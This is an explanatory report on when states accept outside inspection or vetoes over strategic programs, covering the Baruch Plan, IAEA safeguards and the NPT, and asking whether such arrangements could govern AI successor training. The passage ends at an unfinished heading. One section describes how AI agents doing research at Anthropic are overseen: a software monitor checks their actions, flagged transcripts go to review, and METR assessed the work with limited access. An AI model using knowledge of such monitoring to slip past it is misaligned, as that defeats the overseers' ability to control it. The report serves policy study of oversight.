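# When states let outsiders inspect or veto their strategic programs, and whether they would do so for AI successor training

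## What it means to give outsiders a veto, and why the question arises for AI

Governments normally decide what to build, mine, grow and study on their own territory. Since the Second World War, many have given up part of that freedom for technologies that could harm people in other countries, such as nuclear energy, chemistry and research on dangerous viruses. They usually accept inspection, which lets outsiders check what a state is doing but not forbid it. They much more rarely accept a veto, under which a national program may go ahead only if a foreign state or an international body agrees.

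People often confuse inspection with a veto, and the phrase "international control" can mean either. In practice they differ in timing and in who has to make the case. Inspectors come to a program that already exists. If they find a breach, they report it, and other governments must then agree on a response, which may come late or never. Under a veto, a state must win agreement before it acts, and others can refuse without proving that it has done anything wrong.

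The best-known inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has no veto. Founded in 1957, it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors report to a board of member states, which can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council. As Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements, the agency cannot itself act against a state. The Security Council decides on sanctions and military force.

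### Degrees of outside power

Between full national freedom and a full veto there are several intermediate arrangements.

| Degree | What outsiders may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Receive a state's own account of its activities | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention share information about their laboratories voluntarily |
| Inspection | Check that account on the spot | IAEA inspectors verify nuclear material in civilian plants |
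| Agreed limits | Hold a state to a ceiling it accepted in advance | The New START treaty capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each |
| Exemptions granted by others | Allow a named use of something the state has agreed to ban | Parties to the Montreal Protocol let some farmers keep using the ozone-destroying pesticide methyl bromide |
| Prior consent | Refuse a particular step with material or technology they supplied | The United States can stop many of its nuclear customers from reprocessing American-supplied fuel |
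| International ownership | Own and run the dangerous activity themselves | The Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected, proposed this for nuclear energy |

Exemptions and prior consent are vetoes in the plain sense, since a state asks for permission and someone else can refuse. International ownership goes further, because no national program remains to approve. Agreed limits differ from a veto because a government knows the constraint when it accepts it. Under a ceiling of 1,550 warheads, for example, it can do as it likes below the ceiling without foreign approval for its next missile. A government that accepts a veto doesn't know what the other side will refuse in ten years, which is a large part of why so few governments have accepted one.

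Wasil and colleagues compare five agreements, which cover nuclear safeguards, the American-Russian arms reduction treaties, chemical weapons, biological weapons and export controls. The powers they list range from voluntary information-sharing to short-notice inspection. As they describe them, none of the five lets an outside body block a national project in advance. Finding a precedent for a veto therefore means looking beyond the regimes people usually cite.

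"Veto" can also mean each member's power to block decisions in the many international bodies that decide by consensus. This power gives a member no control over another member's program, and it can even weaken existing controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, works by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to the Arrangement's control lists. While an update is blocked, the old list stays in force and new technologies stay off it.

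### Five questions to ask of each case

Regimes that look alike on paper can differ a great deal in what they stop. Five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Who decides?
2. What is the default? If the deciding body reaches no decision, does the activity go ahead, or does it stay forbidden?
3. Does the rule bind the strongest states?
4. How can a state refuse the arrangement, or leave it?
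5. What happened when somebody first tried to use the power?

One government, a committee of experts or a conference of all the members may make the decision, and each has its own interests. A supplier that rules on a customer's request may also be the customer's commercial rival. Councils of states usually favour those with the most advanced industries. On the IAEA's board, for example, 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the other members elect the remaining 22 for two-year terms.

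The default matters most when members disagree, as they usually do on strategic matters. Suppose a committee needs a two-thirds majority to act and splits evenly. If an activity is forbidden until the committee approves it, the state that wants to proceed is blocked. If the activity is allowed until the committee objects, that state can go ahead, even though the rules on voting and membership may be identical.

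The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and this exemption for the strongest states is contentious. A similar exemption in an AI rule would leave out most of the activity the rule was meant to govern, because the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China.

A power that nobody has used is hard to judge. Since 1997 any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been able to demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state, but no member did so in the first 25 years. This may be because the threat deters cheating or because governments don't dare to use it, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

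### What successor training is

Among AI activities, successor training raises the question of a veto most sharply. In successor training, existing AI systems do much or all of the research and engineering needed to train a new AI model.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how developers make a model. The developer first builds a large computer, then uses it to pretrain a model, which means adjusting the model until it predicts a very large body of data well. Afterwards the developer applies further techniques, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), to draw out particular skills. OpenAI tracks pretraining with a score called log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text on average, so lower is better. By the company's own measurements, the score was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. OpenAI adds that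 it was not clear beforehand which abilities would emerge at those levels. A body that had to approve a training run before it began would likewise be ruling on a model whose abilities nobody yet knew.

People do a great deal of work around these stages. Researchers think of changes and design experiments to test them, while engineers write the code, keep the computers running and find out why runs fail. AI systems now do a good part of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published figures on its own work using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, an AI system does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

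By August 2026, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where people still give close direction. None had reached AL5. An AL5 system would identify a problem, decide what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. People therefore still choose the problems, supervise the results and check much of the output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of code as the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

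The scale of the activity limits that supervision in places. About 30,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A software monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human.

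All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company concedes the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. OpenAI also relies on its own assessment when it reports "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, an aim that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* sets beside Anthropic's figures.

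One outside group, the Berkeley nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It credited AI with around 80% of the speed-up but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. In informal polls, staff had put their own gain at up to twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Its interviews suggested that people mostly use the models as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

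METR's position also shows how far inspection falls short of the power to approve. METR inspected at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could strike out anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's conclusions on risk were public within a few months, but it had no power to delay the next model because of them.

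By the definition above, successor training has arguably begun, at least in its weaker form, where AI systems do much of the work. In the stronger form, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Nobody in these accounts claims to have achieved this.

### Why some people want approval to come from abroad

The argument for going beyond national rules starts from competition, because if one laboratory or country holds back alone, the others take the lead. Anthropic made this point in June 2026 when it called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development. A developer's own government may also have little wish to restrain it. In September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research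 and development*. People in other countries would also share the consequences of a serious failure without having had a say in the decision.

Proposals for outside oversight of AI usually cite nuclear precedents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that an international body like the IAEA should oversee AI. Taken literally, this would provide for inspection but not a veto, since the IAEA cannot forbid a reactor. A body that could block a training run would need a different precedent.

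Critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for such comparisons to help. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and collected the objections: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies do much of the development, it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the dangers. She does not dispute these differences, but argues that they can be instructive, because knowing why a policy worked for uranium helps to show why it might fail for software. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, writes that the nuclear model may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor.

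Large computers meet that last condition fairly well, but AI-run research does so much less. If METR is right that faster growth in compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, counting computers would miss much of what has changed.

### How a treaty binds a state

Any outside power over a national program ultimately depends on the consent of the state concerned. A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. By signing, a government shows that it supports the text and becomes obliged not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. By ratifying, the state formally accepts the treaty's obligations. Ratification often requires a domestic vote, and in the United States two thirds of the Senate must agree. The treaty must then enter into force, which may require a set number of ratifications or those of particular states. START II, the second American-Russian arms reduction treaty,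 was signed but never entered into force, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force either.

A treaty in force binds the state but usually does not directly bind the companies inside it. The state has to pass its own laws to make a private factory, for instance, admit foreign inspectors or stop production. Such laws would matter a lot for AI because private companies train the leading American models. If a treaty gave an international body a veto over training, the government would need a national law allowing it to halt a company's training run, and courts willing to enforce that law.

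A state can also consent to decisions that nobody has made yet. It may agree once to a procedure and then be obliged to respect every ruling the procedure produces, including those it voted against. This is how a veto can be legally compatible with sovereignty, and why governments bargain so hard over who votes and what the default is.

Most security treaties let members withdraw. The NPT requires three months' notice and a declaration that extraordinary events have endangered the member's supreme interests, but the member itself judges whether they have. Arrangements short of a treaty are even easier to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment that the United States never ratified, and the United States left it in 2018. Some states stop cooperating without withdrawing. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following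 February, while promising to keep to the limits on warheads. Without inspections, it was much harder for the United States to confirm that Russia was keeping this promise.

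## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international ownership refused

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an arrangement that went further than a veto. It offered to give up its bombs and hand the dangerous parts of its nuclear industry to an international authority, provided that every other country gave up the right to make bomb material. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan, and negotiators argued over it for more than three years without reaching agreement.

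The talks took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. Its members were the countries on the Security Council plus Canada. The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated its terms in Moscow the month before. Washington wanted the commission to proceed by stages, and Moscow wanted it to answer to the Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each have a veto. Both got what they wanted, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. They later quarrelled over both points.

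### Why the American experts gave up on inspection

The American position began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, then the department's second-ranking official. Five consultants gave the committee technical advice. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

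After seven weeks, the consultants unanimously rejected the arrangement most people had in mind, in which states promise not to build bombs and foreign inspectors check that they keep the promise. Uranium passes through much the same plants whether it ends up in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every step from the mine onwards. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which concentrates the kind of uranium bombs need, would require 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists and perhaps even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent such prying as much as anyone, and they doubted that capable people would want a job auditing and looking for bad faith.

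The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that an inspectorate that does no research of its own falls behind the field and can't look for a factory whose working principle it has never heard of. It also argued that inspection leaves the rivalry between countries in place. While each country runs its own plants, each suspects the others of cheating, and the suspicion gives it a reason to start a secret program.

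So the consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. A new Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and do its own research, including on explosives. Countries could still operate research reactors and some power stations under its licence, using "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be very hard to turn into a bomb.

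This would have made violations much easier to recognise, because any plant outside the Authority that made bomb material would be in breach, whatever its owners intended. The scheme also relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling it would be enough. Some of the other technical premises held up poorly. Wu points out that 25 years later nobody had shown in practice that denaturing worked, and that prospectors had found uranium in places where nobody expected it in 1946.

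For a time the idea had wide support in the United States. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts, attributes this to fear of the bomb, the experience of a terrible war, the new influence of the United States and the prestige of the atomic scientists, most of whom backed the report. The support did not last, though Hatz notes that some scholars now want to revive the idea for AI.

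### What Baruch changed

President Truman put Baruch, who was 75 and trusted by Congress, in charge of the negotiations. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he had pledged in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards.

Baruch kept the Authority but weakened its control over the mines. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and a mining engineer on his own team thought it unmanageable. He chose the word "dominion", which could cover licensing and inspecting mines that remained under national or private ownership.

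Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties fixed in advance by the treaty. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants' scheme had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. Acheson thought of it as an alarm that would show early that a country was going for the bomb and leave the others time to respond. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch listed the offences, from illegal possession of a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, because he reckoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

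Nuclear work would have been forbidden by default, because working without a licence would have been an offence. Only the Authority could have done dangerous work, and a country that wanted its own reactor would have needed the Authority's permission. Baruch also wanted the line between dangerous and safe activities to be revised regularly as the science changed, so the list of forbidden work could have grown after a country had signed.

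The new voting rule might have changed little in practice, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States against its will would probably have meant war under any rule. But the proposal threatened the veto, which Moscow had taken care to protect when it tied the commission to the Security Council.

### Controls first, American bombs last

Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only when the controls were working and the punishments were in place. The Authority would start with raw materials, including a survey of the world's uranium, then take over industrial plants and come to explosives last. He gave no dates. Acheson's committee had already written, in its letter attached to the consultants' report, that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when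 the Authority opened.

For the Soviet Union, this meant admitting foreign geologists at the outset while the United States could go on adding to its stockpile.

The consultants accepted that the change would have to come in stages, but they had not wanted to write about them because they thought it bad tactics to put distrust of other countries into the text. They gave way because somebody else would otherwise have written the section. Wu traces the pressure to include it to members of Acheson's committee who worried about the balance of forces. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser to the president, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled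 out as fully as possible in case somebody "doublecrossed" the Americans.

The committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb program.

### The Soviet answer

Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before controls. States would first sign a convention that banned the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each government would pass its own laws against violations, and a committee would study how to ensure compliance. Gromyko also refused any change to the Security Council veto.

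In July Gromyko told one of the commission's committees that foreign inspection was incompatible with the sovereignty of states and that no inspection could by itself guarantee peace. Barnard and colleagues had also concluded that inspection alone could not guarantee peace, which led them to propose international ownership. Gromyko later called that idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because he thought the Authority would interfere in a country's internal affairs. That left him with cooperation between governments as the only real method of control.

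The Soviet government softened its position on inspection somewhat that autumn. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) traces the shift through Stalin's correspondence. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification at all. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In later talks Soviet delegates accepted periodic visits to declared plants, but they refused to have inspectors stationed in the country and offered almost nothing on secret plants.

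At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, with ten members in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The stated Soviet reason, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The vote had no legal effect, because the Security Council had to act on the report and the Soviet Union could block it there. The vote also gave Moscow some idea of how often it would be outvoted in an Authority run by the same countries.

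The Council sent the matter back to the commission, whose second report, in September 1947, tried to answer the sovereignty objection in detail. Under its proposals, the treaty rather than the Authority would set how plants and stockpiles were divided among countries, and inspectors would need a warrant or special consent for some searches. The Soviet Union voted against the report. In the summer of 1948 it vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports, and in November 1949 the General Assembly suspended the talks.

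### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the Soviet refusal is that the order of steps favoured the United States. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, hold that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. The American documents lend this some support. One of the consultants' tests for a good plan was that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other if the plan collapsed. In October 1946 Molotov publicly called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. But besides the timetable, Gromyko also rejected international ownership, free access for inspectors and any limit on the veto. The Americans never offered to stop production first, so it is unknown whether a different order would have helped.

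Wilson Center documents suggest that Stalin's own bomb program was a harder obstacle. He had launched it as a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. As Holloway reads the cables, Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations, but this does not show that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Criticising the plan while offering a reasoned alternative would deny Washington a political advantage. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was at the centre of the talks, so his opinion carries weight, but it is a late recollection, which his son published in 2009. It also implies that American intentions were part of Stalin's reasoning. The cables that Holloway summarises don't show that Stalin ruled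 out every possible deal.

Others suspect that Washington never expected the Soviet Union to accept, and Wu provides some hints of this. The consultants had no illusions about Russia, and Acheson regarded the early stages partly as a test that the United States could break off if another country showed bad faith. Baruch called his terms a basis for discussion, but other governments came to treat them as firm. In July 1946, during the talks, Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that barred exchanging industrial nuclear information with foreign countries until Congress was satisfied that effective safeguards existed.

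The same Act, however, let a future control treaty override its provisions. Several of the scientists and politicians behind the plan grew so disillusioned after the deadlock that they proposed leaving the talks, which suggests they had expected some progress. The evidence shows that officials prepared for a refusal, but not that they wanted one.

Stalin's own bomb program was probably the main reason he refused the plan. Accepting it would have meant stopping that program under foreign supervision while his main rival still held a stockpile, and it is hard to think of a government that would have agreed to this in 1946. The cables don't show whether he would have stopped if the Americans had stopped first.

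### The Soviet bomb and a weaker agency

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Acheson's committee had seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build one within five years. Soviet spies had obtained American secrets during the war, and the Soviet Union had plenty of able scientists to use them. By the time the talks formally ended, the United States had lost the monopoly that the plan's stages were meant to protect.

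President Eisenhower returned to international control in December 1953 with a much smaller proposal, Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. Neither superpower would have to open or close any facilities at home. The Soviet government was sceptical but joined the negotiations, partly to keep the United States from dominating civilian nuclear energy, and it backed India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards. The new agency, the IAEA, was established in 1957. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that Eisenhower also wanted to draw public attention away from nuclear weapons and to shape the emerging world order. In her account, governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

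A little of the Baruch Plan's idea of international control survives in the Statute, the founding treaty of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article XII gives the agency the right to examine and approve the design of nuclear facilities, to ensure that they will not serve a military purpose and that safeguards can work there. The agency must also approve how a country reprocesses spent fuel, and it can require the country to deposit surplus plutonium with it. These rights apply only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have asked it to apply safeguards.

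The International Atomic Energy Agency's powers to approve plant designs and hold plutonium deposits have had little effect. Most countries bought reactors and fuel directly from the United States or another supplier, so few projects went through the agency. Its 1965 safeguards rules limited design approval to checking whether inspectors could do their work at a plant. Between 1978 and 1982 member states discussed an international plutonium store based on the deposit clause, but they could not agree on one, and the clause has remained unused.

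## Nuclear safeguards: inspection without a veto, and the Iran deal

The IAEA did not use its rights to approve designs and hold plutonium, but its inspectors came to visit nuclear plants around the world regularly. Their authority comes from agreements that the agency signs with individual states. Until 1970 these covered particular plants or shipments. Under these older agreements, a state promised only that the covered items would not serve any military purpose, according to an IAEA comparison of the old and new systems. The state could run other plants that inspectors never saw.

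The NPT, in force since March 1970, requires much more of every member except the five nuclear-weapon states: they must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether they bought it abroad or made it at home. A committee of about fifty governments worked out the standard terms in 1970 and 1971, and the agency published them as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). An agreement on these terms is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

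### How a comprehensive safeguards agreement works

Under the terms in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a state first sends the agency a report on all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it leaves out mines and ore mills.

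From then on the state keeps its own accounts. It divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", often a single plant or part of one, and records everything that enters or leaves each area. It reports changes to the agency every month, and the operator periodically takes inventory of each area. The agency checks the state's figures much as an outside auditor checks a company's, except that its inspectors also weigh containers and take samples.

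Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. An inspector may put a seal on a store of plutonium, or install a camera above the pool where a reactor's used fuel is kept. If the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody has to measure the contents again. Specialists call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, the agency has to find and measure the material again.

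On routine inspections, inspectors have access only to the records and to "strategic points", places in the plant that the state and the agency have agreed on in advance. They give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and usually a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. The state can turn down individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest. Inspection is also capped each year, at 50 days of one inspector's time for a reactor.

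Safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also gives estimates of how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

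| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Inspectors therefore come most often to plants with separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Some critics think the amounts that inspections aim to detect are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the amounts for both materials should be about eight times smaller, which would mean about 1 kg of plutonium. If the critics are right, a state with skilled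 designers could take enough for several bombs before it reached the current amount.

When the figures don't add up, the agency asks the state to explain. If the answers don't satisfy the director general, he reports to the agency's board, which can call on the state to take an urgent step "without delay". The board may refer a state to the Security Council merely because the agency can't verify that all the material is still in peaceful use, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the board. The board's only other sanction is to withdraw the agency's help and privileges.

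### A worked material balance

The accounts compare what the books imply a plant should contain with what the operator finds there. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the usual formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end.

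Accounting for nuclear material at a reactor is mostly a matter of counting fuel assemblies. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) has a sample ledger for a power reactor that starts with 702 assemblies, ships out 70, receives 100, then ships out another 34 and another 70. That leaves 628 on the books, which matches the operator's count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. To steal an assembly without changing the count, a thief would have to leave a dummy in its place.

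Nuclear material is much harder to account for in plants that handle it as liquid or powder. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel begins the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg in used fuel and ships out 792 kg. At the end of the year, its staff find 22 kg in its tanks and stores.

MUF = (20 + 800 − 792) − 22 = 6 kg

The 6 kg gap is three quarters of a significant quantity. The material may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be off. The agency's glossary puts the expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) for a plant of this kind at 1% of throughput, which is 8 kg here, so an honest operator could easily report a gap of 6 kg.

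Suppose the agency raises the alarm only when the gap exceeds a threshold that a plant with no theft would pass in one year out of twenty. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 kg, the threshold is 1.645 × 8, or about 13 kg. A theft of 8 kg over the year would then trigger the alarm only about a quarter of the time. At the same rate of false alarms, a theft would have to reach about 26 kg, more than three significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of detection.

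Balancing the books every month helps detect a sudden theft. Each balance would then cover about 67 kg, and its uncertainty would fall below 1 kg, leaving aside errors in measuring what remains in the plant. A loss of 8 kg in one month would be obvious, but a theft of 700 grams a month would still be hard to detect. At a plant ten times the size, the uncertainty over a year would be 80 kg. The agency therefore can't rely on accounting alone at such plants, and adds cameras, seals and the near-constant presence of inspectors.

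### No permission needed to build

The agency has no say in whether a country builds any of these plants. States originally had to send it the design of a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. Since the early 1990s, they have had to send it as soon as they decide to build. Inspectors may check that the plant matches the drawings. But INFCIRC/153 lists what the agency may use the design for, such as choosing where to measure and where to put cameras, and the list does not include rejecting the plant.

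Several other clauses keep the agency from indirectly slowing a program down. Inspectors must avoid hampering or delaying the construction, start-up or operation of a plant, and they can't give its staff orders. A state notifies the agency before it exports a significant amount of nuclear material, but the agency can't hold up the shipment.

A state can even take nuclear material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the agency and agree with it on when safeguards stop and resume, but the agency's agreement explicitly does not involve approving the military activity.

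So a state can go ahead by default. A government may build an enrichment plant, and even enrich uranium close to the level used in bombs, without breaking its safeguards agreement, provided it declares the material and lets inspectors check it.

### Why West Germany, Japan and others accepted

West Germany and Japan had the industry to make nuclear weapons in the 1960s and good reason to fear a nuclear-armed neighbour. Both resented the NPT. Franz Josef Strauss, then the West German finance minister, likened it to the Treaty of Versailles. West Germany signed in November 1969 and Japan in February 1970, but they ratified only in 1975 and 1976, after they knew how the inspections would work.

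West Germany and Japan could do without a bomb because of their alliances with the United States. West Germany belonged to NATO and had a large American garrison, while Japan had a security treaty with Washington. A government that trusted these guarantees gave up less by renouncing nuclear weapons than India, for example, would have. India had no such ally, and China had tested a bomb in 1964.

Both countries also joined the NPT because staying outside would have put their fuel supply at risk. They wanted nuclear power, and most of their planned reactors needed enriched uranium, which in the West came almost entirely from the United States. American suppliers already attached conditions to it, including rights to refuse certain uses. The NPT lets exporters supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards, and its members promise one another the fullest possible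 exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.

The two governments also helped write the inspection rules. They mainly feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets or disrupt production, to the advantage of American and British competitors. Much of INFCIRC/153 is meant to address these fears. The idea of limiting inspectors to strategic points came largely from the West German research centre at Karlsruhe. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets, and a state can insist that inspectors study sensitive drawings on its own premises instead of taking them to Vienna. The ceilings on inspection also spared both countries the large number of inspectors that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had expected in 1946.

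Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, had been inspecting plants in West Germany and its other member states since around 1960, and its five non-nuclear members didn't want it replaced. When they signed the NPT, they said they would accept safeguards only through an agreement that included Euratom and left their obligations to it intact. The agreement, signed in 1973, lets the IAEA rely partly on Euratom's work while making its own checks. Japan then asked for treatment as good as Euratom's and got it. EU members still accept both sets of inspectors, according to Hiroshima for Peace, while Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency. States may find it easier to admit inspectors from neighbours in the same organisation than from outsiders, especially when the inspections are mutual.

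The Americans also offered to be inspected themselves. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, an account by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected in 1967 to a treaty that would require safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. That December, President Lyndon Johnson promised to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer. The American promise was enough for West Germany and Japan, which ratified the NPT before the agreement was signed in 1977 and long before it took effect in December 1980.

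These reasons are hard to separate because the same governments had all of them at once. The alliances probably mattered most for giving up the bomb. Both governments also waited a long time to ratify, until they had seen the details of inspection, which suggests that those details mattered too.

### The complaint about the five exempt states

The American offer reduced the inequality in the NPT but did not remove it. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States now all have voluntary agreements with the agency, but they choose which plants to offer and may withdraw material from safeguards. The agency inspects only a selection of the plants offered. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's finding for that year that material in the five states' selected plants had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from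 safeguards as provided for in the agreements".

Countries without nuclear weapons have complained about this since the NPT was negotiated, because they carry the burden of inspection while the states with the most dangerous material are largely free of it. India refused to join the treaty, calling it discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out. The agency inspects only particular plants and materials in these three countries.

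Defenders reply that safeguards exist to detect the diversion of material to bombs, so there is little point in inspecting a country that is allowed to make them. This is a good answer to the charge that the inspections are illogical, but a weaker one to the charge that they are unfair. The NPT tries to address the second charge through a bargain in which the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five states still have nuclear weapons and no deadline for giving them up.

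The exemption can also be defended as practical, because the nuclear powers would not have signed a treaty that opened their weapons plants to inspection, and without a treaty there might be many more nuclear states. Most governments seem to have accepted this reasoning, however grudgingly. The NPT has about 190 members, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely, although West Germany, Italy and others had insisted in the 1960s on an initial 25-year term so that they could reconsider.

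### The first refusal: North Korea in 1993

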